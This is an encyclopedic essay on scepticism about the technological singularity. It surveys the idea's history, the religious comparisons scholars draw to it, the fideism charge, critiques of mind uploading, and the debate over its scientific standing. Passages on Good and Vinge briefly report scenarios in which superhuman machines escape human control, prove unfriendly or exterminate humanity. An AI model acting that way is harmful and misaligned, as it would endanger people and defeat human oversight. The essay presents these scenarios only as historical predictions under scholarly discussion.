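# Public scepticism about the technological singularity and the standing of its advocates

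## What the singularity claim says and who has made it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and drives change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The prediction goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. Since then, a computer scientist who wrote novels, a roboticist, an inventor and several philosophers have restated it, often giving a date. Some of these advocates look forward to the event, while others dread it. Many people outside their circle believe neither the prediction nor the people making it.

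### From an obituary to a NASA symposium

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways familiar to them. This summary is the whole record of the conversation. It contains no date, no mechanism and no reference to thinking machines, and because the wording is Ulam's, nobody can be sure that von Neumann used the word. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but the calamity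 von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He said this would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) set out the version of the argument that people still quote. Good was then working at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and the paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, an academic series.

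Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this the "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build one before 2000. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how later machines would work, since machines would design them.

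In *The Singularity*, published in an academic journal, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided the argument into three claims. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. If that happens, there will soon be superintelligence, which he pictured as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He based the first claim on brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently.

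Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computer could reproduce human thought, and John Searle denied that a simulated brain would have a mind. David Chalmers answered that the argument for a singularity doesn't require an ordinary computer, and that a machine which acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. His position is weaker on another point. He conceded that the argument assumes intelligence is one measurable thing that can be compared between very different systems, and anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the argument without disputing the rest.

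People often confuse Good's argument with a different one about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves machines running on the newest computers. Their first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would become infinite after four years. This is the only version of the singularity claim that has a singularity in the mathematical sense, and the laws of physics rule out its literal form. Chalmers pointed out that the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion don't depend on each other.

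Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. Jayme Lynn Blaschke, interviewing him for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, introduced him as a retired professor of computer science at San Diego State University who had won Hugo awards for his science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* page reprints his recollection that he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put it into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, comparing the transition to the centre of a black hole. He complained partly as a novelist that nobody could write a believable story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

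His famous statement came ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

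Vinge based the date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, which would leave the machines of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and the world would enter a golden age in which progress ended. But if a singularity was possible, he thought nobody could stop it, because the economic and military advantages of automation would defeat any ban. He named human extinction among its possible results.

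His own readers began mocking the idea almost at once. By the spring of 1994, a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* was describing talk of the singularity as an illness whose sufferers declared microelectronics a doomed industry and genetic engineering obsolete.

### Roboticist, inventor, institute, philosopher

Hans Moravec, of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he says he began with the retina, whose function is fairly well understood, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to match its detection of edges and motion. Scaling up to the whole brain by number of neurons gave 10 trillion operations a second. Scaling by volume, as he did in the 1990s, gave 100 trillion, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.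 In his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that machines with that much computing power would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The figures of 10 and 100 trillion estimate only computing power, and a computer that fast would still need a program that thinks.

Ray Kurzweil made the claim famous. He is an inventor whose products include speech recognition and music synthesisers, and he has argued his case mainly in books for a general audience. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his 2005 definition of the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He has kept to two dates, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, both based on his curves of exponential improvement in information technology. In a 2024 interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he said he had made the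 2029 prediction as early as 1999, the year of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called human-level AI "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human minds to follow. He put it in 2045, when he expected newly created machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

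Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is better than his forecast for 2045 because it comes with a test. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for judges to take it for a person. The 2045 date depends on a threshold he chose himself. The forecasting project AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a profound disruption should arrive at a billionfold increase, and not with the events he predicts for the early 2030s. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reaffirmed 2045 but made the forecast vaguer still by describing the singularity as a merger of human brains with AI and calling the word a metaphor that implies no infinite rate of change. The book's jacket gives his job as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google.

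Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no comparable post in a university or a large company, developed his version on the internet. In a 1996 web article he predicted a singularity by 2021; he later marked the page obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing the estimate. In September 1998 he was debating the subject with Vinge and others on an email list for the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for human enhancement (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He founded the Singularity Institute, which ran a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* restates Good's argument but ends its quotation from him just before the condition about docility. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, also published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), his debate with the economist Robin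 Hanson. The book's biographical note calls Yudkowsky "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement".

The claim gained academic respectability through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in a futures studies journal, made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature and called it a must-read. The claim has since gained a different kind of respectability from industry, and in July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived.

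### One word, several claims

These people made different predictions. In a 2007 post on MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a mild claim and a strong one. The accelerating-change school, which he associated with Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. In the strong version, it follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind. In the strong version, the future is wholly unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart, just as you would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that smarter minds will build still smarter ones. In the strong version, this process resembles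 a nuclear chain reaction. It keeps going if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies out if the average stays below one.

The mild claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Extending today's computing curves past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts Vinge, who thinks such a prediction impossible. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's idea, on which progress would outpace the old curve. Kurzweil replies to Vinge that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. Evidence that technology does not follow smooth curves would weaken Kurzweil's dates but not Good's argument.

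Yudkowsky complained that people who learn the word from "a blog post about a newspaper article" give it a further meaning, that some nerds expect some huge, unspecified thing to happen and it is all "geek religion". Many lay sceptics probably have something close to this in mind. The advocates share the blame for the confusion, since they also disagree about the proper sense. Yudkowsky regarded Vinge's event horizon as the original meaning, while Chalmers took Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning and considered unpredictable acceleration a loose use of the word.

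Amnon Eden, of a London think tank called the Sapience Project, proposed in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means growth at an increasing rate in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point past which people cannot see. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond human ones that IQ scores lose their meaning. This definition helps to locate disagreements. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones in cosmic evolution. The definition fits the history less well, because Eden treats von Neumann's remark as canonical, yet that remark does not mention superintelligence. Vinge noticed the same gap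 and thought von Neumann had only "normal progress" in mind.

Eden's more useful distinction is between a machine singularity, which produces artificial minds separate from people, and a singularity of enhanced humans, which comes from merging biology with technology. Writers usually present the first as a danger and the second as an escape from disease and ageing. Bostrom and the later Yudkowsky write about the machine kind, and Kurzweil writes about the human kind. Vinge allowed for both and thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier route. Advocates are often describing different events, so a newspaper reader who sees Kurzweil's promise of long life one week and a warning of extinction the next could reasonably mistake the difference for a contradiction.

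### What a doubter may be doubting

Someone who says "I don't believe in the singularity" may mean that it will not happen, that it will not happen when advocates say, that it will not be as good or as terrible as they say, or that they do not deserve to be believed. A person can hold one of these views without the others. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but wrote in the same paragraph that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Vinge was sure that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, but admitted that he would be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who were part of the institute's own circle, treated the arrival of human-level AI, a rapid explosion after it, and the consequences separately.

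Doubt about the speakers is the most personal of the four kinds, and it often comes first. In the introduction to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview on Scientific American's former blog network, the science journalist John Horgan puts Yudkowsky's title of "decision theorist" in quotation marks, then names him as an example of a smart person who believes preposterous things.

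Some of this doubt comes from where the idea was discussed. Chalmers observed that after Good the discussion took place mostly outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. Ideas developed there miss the criticism of referees and rival specialists. But Good published in an academic series and his colleagues largely ignored him, so academic neglect is poor evidence that anyone had examined the idea and rejected it.

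How much the speaker matters depends on the claim. Good states his premises, so a reader can test them without knowing anything about him. But to accept a date such as 2029 or 2045, a lay reader has to trust the forecaster's choice of trends and his judgement about what they lead to, so it is fair to ask about his profession, record and employer.

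## The charge that belief in the singularity is a religion

Critics of the singularity have often likened its advocates to preachers, a comparison that matters to lay readers who have to take forecasters on trust. The casual version of the charge is a joke about people who promise eternal life and name the year. Scholars of religion have argued more carefully that the best-known advocates took over the structure of apocalyptic belief, the expectation that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it, and gave machines the part that Jews and Christians gave to God. Some philosophers have made a separate charge, that people accept the singularity on faith, without evidence. Either charge can hold without the other, because a belief's religious origins do not determine whether there is evidence for it.

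### Geraci's four features

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, used the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a group of popular science books, chiefly two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He compared them in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation and the letters of Paul, and found the same four features in both: a divided world, a sense of alienation from it, a transcendent new world, and new bodies to live there.

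The ancient texts divide the world between good and evil. Evil has the upper hand for now, and good people will suffer until God steps in. Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide the person into a valuable mind and a body that holds it back, because a human brain learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. The alienation follows from this division. Moravec wrote that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst aspect of personal death.

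Both sets of writers expect a new world soon and regard it as certain. In the ancient texts God has planned it, while in Kurzweil's books it is guaranteed by the "Law of Accelerating Returns", his claim that orderly systems, including human culture, must grow exponentially. The kingdom of God is replaced by cyberspace, where minds copied from their brains ("uploaded") will live as software. Later these minds will spread through the universe and turn its "dumb" matter into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

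Ancient believers also expected to need different bodies, glorified and angelic, because sin had tainted the ones they had. Singularity advocates expect uploaded minds to begin in robot bodies and later give up physical bodies altogether. Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Advocates also expect the dead to return. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person's identity lies in a neural pattern, so a detailed enough simulation of a dead person would be as good as the original.

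The parallel is close, and Kurzweil openly called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. The parallel is weakest on the divided world, because a war between good and evil is a different kind of division from a contrast between mind and body. Not every author on Geraci's list fits, either. The engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

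A more serious limit of the religious reading is that the despised body, the longing to leave it and the new body all belong to uploading, which Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need. Good did open his 1965 paper by saying that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", a sentence that the sociologist of religion Oliver Krüger calls a prophetic confession. Krüger's *"The Singularity is near!"* (2021) also recounts that Good thought in 1962 that future Russian and American machines might merge into one world government and keep the peace, which is a hope of salvation. But the strength of his argument doesn't depend on these hopes. So the religious reading explains a great deal about Moravec and Kurzweil and much less about an advocate who expects only very capable machines.

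Geraci wrote that his concern applied whether or not the predictions came true, because popular science shapes what the public expects of robots. He did not claim to have refuted anyone. His evidence about how far the ideas had spread is mixed. In a survey he promoted through robots.net and other channels, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, but the respondents were not a sample of the public, and those who had read a book may not have believed it. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims.

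Geraci uses history to explain, in part, how a Christian pattern got into books by writers who mostly reject the Christian God. He cites the historian David Noble, who argues that Western technology often grew out of religious projects, including Christian millenarianism (the expectation of a thousand-year kingdom on earth) and the wish to regain the perfection of Adam. On this account, engineers once stated the religious purpose openly, and recent authors have disguised it.

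Geraci's other evidence is Japan. If robots by themselves inspired dreams of leaving the body, Japanese writers should have had those dreams too. Instead, Geraci found people fitting robots into the existing world. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests often performed rituals when robots arrived in a factory, and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. In 1928 some Japanese offered prayers to a golden automaton built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The contrast suggests that the apocalyptic story is a Western way of imagining intelligent machines, one of several possible. But this is only one comparison, and Geraci himself asked for considerably more data. A culture's religion can also shape its stories about a machine without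 affecting whether engineers can build it.

Other scholars have looked for the origins of the belief in particular Christian doctrines. In *A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008), Michael Zimmerman traced the idea of superhuman successors to theosis, the teaching that human beings can become godlike, and followed it from St Paul through Luther and Hegel to Kurzweil. DeLashmutt, in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, wrote that Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler give technology ultimate significance. Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* is about the wider transhumanist movement, whose supporters believe that people can use reason and technology to overcome the limits of human life and ability. Many of them expect a singularity.

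### Heaven, the frontier and the Rapture

In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with popular American Christian books because ancient texts are remote from modern readers. He chose three evangelical authors, Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, whose combined sales he thought might exceed 100 million copies.

Lindsey gave the most detailed timetable. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, he predicted that Christ would first take all true believers up into the air, which many evangelicals call the Rapture. Seven years of tribulation would follow, then a thousand years of peace, a last rebellion, and a new heaven and earth. Jesus had said that "this generation" would see these things. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, so he expected them within forty years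 or so of that date. Kurzweil divides the history of the cosmos into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. Intelligence then saturates the matter around it, spreads until the whole universe is intelligent, and may go on to create other universes. Kurzweil also discusses a suggestion that advanced civilisations build a new universe and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of Lindsey's Rapture. Cole-Turner concluded that both men expect the great changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

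Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about the cause. Lindsey believes God does everything and technology makes matters worse, whereas Kurzweil expects people to build the technology that starts the process and superhuman intelligence to finish it. Warren would count Kurzweil's ambition as a sin, since he told his readers that the promise of becoming a god is Satan's oldest temptation. Cole-Turner found Kurzweil's confidence that all will end well closer to the view of Bell, who doubts that a loving God would send billions to hell. He matched Lindsey's war of cosmic powers with Vinge's fear that superhuman minds might not be friendly. The philosopher Eric Steinhart suggests a neater match in *Digital Theology* (2012), which likens computer-inspired hopes of immortality to post-millenarianism, the Christian doctrine that the world will improve until it is ready for Christ's return.

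The comparison with religion is loose, since it can pair one advocate with several quite different Christians and another advocate with someone else. Some theologians think it flatters the advocates. According to Geraci and Robinson, Noreen Herzfeld granted that digital technology might offer advantages like those that religions promise, but found the advocates at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence.

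Krüger focused more on the structure of the story and the role of the storyteller than on heaven. Christian prophecies list signs that the end is near, and Kurzweil publishes milestones he expects to precede the singularity and grades his earlier predictions. According to the scholar Ernst Benz, Christian writers long believed that history speeds up as salvation approaches, and Kurzweil's curves also show acceleration. Krüger also drew on a national myth, the American frontier, and described the singularity as a last frontier that people cannot cross alone but artificial intelligence can. He called the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009), in which a film crew follows Kurzweil on his lecture tours and celebrities praise him, a modern legend of the saints.

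Krüger takes care to note differences between belief in the singularity and religion. The Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem at length, while Vinge and Kurzweil say that nobody can describe the world after the singularity. Jews and Christians have generally made salvation depend on a person's conduct, but the singularity offers immortality to everybody. Among the churches Krüger considered, only the Universalists did the same. Kurzweil's Unitarian upbringing does not seem to explain this promise, since Krüger notes that advocates with other upbringings make it too. Krüger draws a much weaker parallel when he points out that the American science adviser Vannevar Bush proclaimed science "the endless frontier" in 1945 and that Kurzweil put its end exactly a century later. Kurzweil took 2045 from his projections of computing power, and the hundred-year interval is not evidence of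 any other influence.

His history also gives the advocates predecessors in the Enlightenment. Condorcet, Gibbon, Adam Smith and Kant all thought that knowledge or technology advanced at an increasing pace, and they based this on the past as well as on their hopes. A believer in accelerating progress may have inherited the idea from them as easily as from the Bible.

The critics' favourite phrase, "the rapture of the nerds", grew out of jokes that circulated close to the movement. Krüger quotes a 1998 glossary entry that defined the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" and a black hole in the worldview of the Extropians, the enthusiasts among whom Yudkowsky debated it. The entry survived because Anders Sandberg, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, quoted it on his website. It does not mention nerds, but Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) does, when a character dismisses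 the singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". The novel is full of uploaded minds, and the character's remark is poor evidence of what Stross thought in 2005. Roberto Paura later used the phrase in the title of *A Rapture of the Nerds?*, a scholarly comparison of transhumanist and Christian ideas about the end of the world.

### What believers call themselves

Many advocates resent the label. In the principles he wrote for "Singularitarians" around 2000, Yudkowsky insisted that the technological singularity was sharply distinct from religious ideas. Krüger reports that in the same document he promised "the true Utopia", with endless growth for every human being and life without end. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a contributor to Singularity Weblog answered the novelist William Gibson's phrase "Geek Rapture" by declaring the singularity atheist,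 since it would make gods and religions redundant. But he added that people would replace God's imaginary powers with real ones, which a critic could quote in support of the charge.

The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, responded more calmly. Hughes (2007) listed life extension, a diversity of religious creeds, and "philosophical fallibilism", a willingness to re-examine one's assumptions, among the movement's values. Fallibilism distinguishes the movement from a creed, provided that people act on it. Hughes also did not treat the religious comparison as an insult, and used the phrase "techno-millennial imagination" in the title of his 2012 essay on the politics of transhumanism.

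Others welcome the comparison. Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, identifies the final state of the universe with God and calls the technological singularity a small step on the way there. *Super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012) reprints part of a manifesto of "cosmist convictions", according to which science will achieve "most of the promises of religions", including resurrection of the dead by "copying them to the future". Kurzweil's position is between acceptance and rejection. Asked whether God exists, he has answered "not yet", which makes God a product of the process.

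A few groups have founded something like a church. VoegelinView's *Technological Religions* traces the influence of singularity belief on Way of the Future, the AI church of the engineer Anthony Levandowski, and on Theta Noir, a collective that uses ritual to celebrate the coming of a superorganism "born of code". Such groups show that people can make a religion out of the singularity, but not that everyone who expects it has done so.

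Whether the broader movement counts as a religion depends on the definition. Geraci used that of the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups fit this definition, although they call themselves philosophical or scientific, but so, it seems, does a good deal of philosophy and science fiction. If religion means worship, clergy, sacred texts and rites for birth and death, most advocates have none of these. Deciding whether the label applies settles little. The philosophers who attacked the belief as a kind of faith asked the more important question of what reasons believers have.

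### Belief without evidence

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, made this charge with Alexander Bringsjord and, in the published version, Paul Bello. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* begins with propositions that are "weighty-and-unseen", meaning that they assert the existence of a momentous being or event that nobody has yet observed. Its model examples are the miracles of Christianity, and it puts the claim that the singularity will arrive within a century or so in the same category. The charge does not concern heaven or new bodies.

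They then allowed three views of when a person ought to believe such a proposition. A rationalist requires a deductive proof or argument. An empiricist requires direct perception of the being or event. A fideist holds that one should believe without evidence, or even against it. They argued that the deductive arguments for the singularity fail and that nobody has perceived it, so its believers are fideists. Fideism has had serious defenders in religion, such as Kierkegaard, but in their view it has no place in science and engineering.

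The Bringsjords and Bello attacked the deductive arguments by challenging the first of Chalmers's three claims, that human-level AI will come unless something prevents it. They pointed out that human minds might be information processors more powerful than any ordinary computer. If so, and if AI runs on ordinary computers, AI will never reach the human level. They concluded that the claim is not certain. They are right, but this does not damage Chalmers's position, because he had already accepted that the claim could be false and had given only modest odds that it would come true this century.

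Two advocates published replies in the same volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*. Michael Anissimov answered that cognitive science gives good reason to think the brain does ordinary computation, and that the alternative rests on a wish to see human beings as special. Vinge thought proof was the wrong standard. He wrote that deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that where experiment is impossible, people planning for the future should compare several scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each. He cheerfully admitted that some of those involved might hold their views on faith, and thought that entrepreneurs without faith would produce fewer failures and fewer innovations.

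Vinge's reply identifies a gap in the argument. Most beliefs about the future that people call reasonable, such as a doctor's prognosis or an insurer's estimate of next year's fires, rest on inference from past cases. The three views do not easily accommodate such inference, since nobody can perceive or deduce next year's fires. In the thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* on LessWrong, a forum with many sympathisers among its members, a commenter raised a further objection by noting that the Bringsjords had announced that arguments for the singularity existed and that they would debunk them. Relying on bad arguments makes advocates mistaken but not fideists, because fideists think they need no arguments, and few advocates have ever said that.

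The Bringsjords did offer one piece of evidence against the singularity. They wrote that anyone could see that a bright toddler makes a mockery of any machine that tries to use human language. That was fair at the time but is now false. The published version also proposed a milestone, that a computer should write a program by itself when given a simple function in mathematical notation. Vinge replied that this sounded doable on the computers of 2012, and language models now routinely do far harder programming. By the critics' own test, then, the observable evidence has shifted towards human-level AI. It has shifted much less towards Good's further claim that such machines would set off an intelligence explosion, so a believer who treats fluent chatbots as proof of the whole prediction is still taking a good part of it on faith.

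### Proudfoot's case against software immortality

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, directly attacked the promise of eternal life. She and her colleague Jack Copeland set out most of the argument for general readers in *AI's New Promise* (Proudfoot and Copeland 2012). They start with futurists' promises that a computer can run the program that makes up your mind, that you will live on after your body fails, and that superhuman machines will bring back everyone who has already died. They then test each assumption in the chain on which these promises depend.

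Uploading first requires copying a mind. Kurzweil says that scanning will capture a brain's "salient" details, but nobody knows whether these are neurons, molecules or something smaller. It is also unknown whether the brain's activity is the kind of computation that a computer can reproduce. Even if engineers succeed, the simulation must also have a mind, with feelings as well as clever answers. If a computer cannot enjoy strawberries and cream, to use Alan Turing's example, then neither can your upload, and it is doubtful that a being without your pleasures and affections would be you.

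The hardest link to establish is that a simulation, even one with thoughts and feelings, is the same person as the one who died. Kurzweil proposed a test in which an upload counts as you if it can convince a human judge that it is you. Proudfoot and Copeland imagine an actor who spends the last ten years of his life studying Kurzweil. After the actor's death, his upload imitates Kurzweil well enough to pass the test, even though it is not Kurzweil.

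Most futurists hold that a person is a pattern, so an upload is you if it has your brain's pattern. Proudfoot (2016), in *Heavenly Computation*, shows how this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a woman, A, dies and a company starts up two copies of her, B and C. Both have her pattern, so each is identical with A, and B and C must therefore be identical with each other. But B could be selling insurance in Slough while C is an astrologer in an Indian ashram (an example from Proudfoot and Copeland), and one person cannot lead both lives at once. Even if the company promised never to run two copies, the problem would remain, because a second copy would still be possible, and futurists recommend making backups.

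Finally, futurists rely on the goodwill of the machines, expecting superhuman AI to resurrect everybody out of curiosity about the past, gratitude to its makers or pity for human lives. Proudfoot objects that this attributes human attitudes to minds that might find them primitive, and that theologians have made the same mistake about God. She concludes that futurists typically tailor their afterlife to fit religious doctrine or, like religious believers, invent it to manage their fear of death.

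In the published reply, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen agreed with her about religion but not about logic. He found it obvious that the software afterlife copies the religious one, and added that even an atheist grows up surrounded by the idea of an afterlife and may be tempted to give it a scientific form. But he dismissed the puzzles about identity as nitpicking. He argued that personal identity is vague and changes over a lifetime, so exact rules about identical things don't apply to it. Continuity of body and personality makes someone the same person at fifty as at ten. A person resurrected from records decades after death would lack that continuity, but one who gradually replaced body parts with electronics might keep it.

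Proudfoot and Copeland had already proposed treating "that upload is you" as a statement that may be neither wholly true nor wholly false, and Proudfoot has suggested that futurists could use fuzzy logic to make this precise. Steinhart dropped the requirement of identity altogether and argued that you survive if a good enough successor does. Proudfoot asks why a fact about somebody else's future should make it true that you will live again. The disagreement remains open, and a patient considering cryonics has good reason to care about it, but it matters less to the singularity. Even if her argument succeeds completely and nobody will live for ever as software, machines might still exceed human intelligence and transform the world.

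### How much a resemblance should count

Advocates answer all the historical comparisons by arguing that the origin of a belief does not settle its truth. In the same LessWrong thread, readers discussed Stross's argument, which traced transhumanism to the Russian religious thinker Nikolai Fedorov. One reader, who described himself as less sympathetic to transhumanism than most, enjoyed the history but called the argument guilt by association. Another wrote that Fedorov's religion would matter only if modern transhumanists shared some of his other mistaken beliefs.

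Defenders also point to a difference in mechanism. Lindsey wrote that believers would rise into the air "without benefit of science, space suits, or interplanetary rockets". His Rapture happens because God wills it, so there is no process to examine. Good's intelligence explosion, if it happens, will happen because machines do engineering work, and people can check at each stage whether the machines are doing it. This reply is strong for AI that improves AI, but weaker for resurrecting the dead, for which nobody has described a working method.

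A third reply is that advocates can revise their dates, as forecasters do, but prophets also revise theirs. Cole-Turner recalls that the first Christians expected the resurrection of the dead within a few decades, and when it did not come, they changed the expectation and kept their faith. A forecaster differs from a prophet here if he says beforehand what would show him to be wrong, as Vinge did in 1993. Krüger observes that Moravec and Minsky became more cautious as they aged, while Kurzweil's predictions became bolder. In 1999 Kurzweil expected people and machines to have merged by 2099, and in 2005 he promised the transformation for 2045.

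Resemblance to religion cannot refute the claim, but it can still count as evidence against it. A reader who cannot judge an argument by its content may reasonably consider what it resembles, just as people distrust an investment that sounds like earlier frauds. Suppose a reader gives the singularity a 10 percent chance before noticing its apocalyptic style, and that this style is three times as common among false predictions as among true ones, say 60 percent against 20 percent. Out of 1,000 predictions with a 10 percent chance of being true, 100 would be true and 900 false. Of these, 20 true predictions and 540 false ones would sound apocalyptic. Only 20 of the 560 apocalyptic predictions, or about 3.6 percent, would be true, so the reader's confidence should fall from 10 percent to about 3.6 percent. A reader who began at 50 percent should fall to 25 percent.

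The factor of three is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one, which would depend on which predictions were counted. The style would look damning if the count covered only religious sects that named the date of the end, but not if it included warnings about nuclear weapons, which exist and could end the present world. Lindsey identified the Bible's fire and brimstone with nuclear war, so a false prophecy can refer to a real danger.

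Critics can also make the mistake of counting the same clue several times. Applying the factor of three separately to each of Geraci's four features would divide the odds by 81 and lower a 10 percent belief to about 0.14 percent. But the features usually occur together, since an author who hopes to leave the body will naturally complain about it and look forward to a new one.

Readers also should not discount all of an advocate's claims equally because of their religious style. Style matters less the more closely a reader can examine how something is supposed to work. It therefore matters most for promises such as universal resurrection, which match an old human wish and come with no known method, and least for an argument like Good's, since readers can test each of its premises.

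## The dispute over whether singularity claims count as science

Testing the premises of an argument like Good's requires people who have the right training and think the argument deserves their time, and many have thought it doesn't. From 2008 onwards, scientists and science writers called the singularity a cult, a myth and a pseudoscience. Advocates responded with academic papers, an edited volume and, increasingly, different words for the same idea. Much of the dispute is about who may speak for science, which scientists have argued about before.

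### How scientists draw the line

Philosophers and sociologists long looked for a rule that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if observation could in principle refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed instead to the norms of scientific life, such as organised scepticism. By the 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed, because the proposed criteria often fit other activities and excluded work by real scientists. Journal editors, funding bodies and school administrators still separated science from non-science every day.

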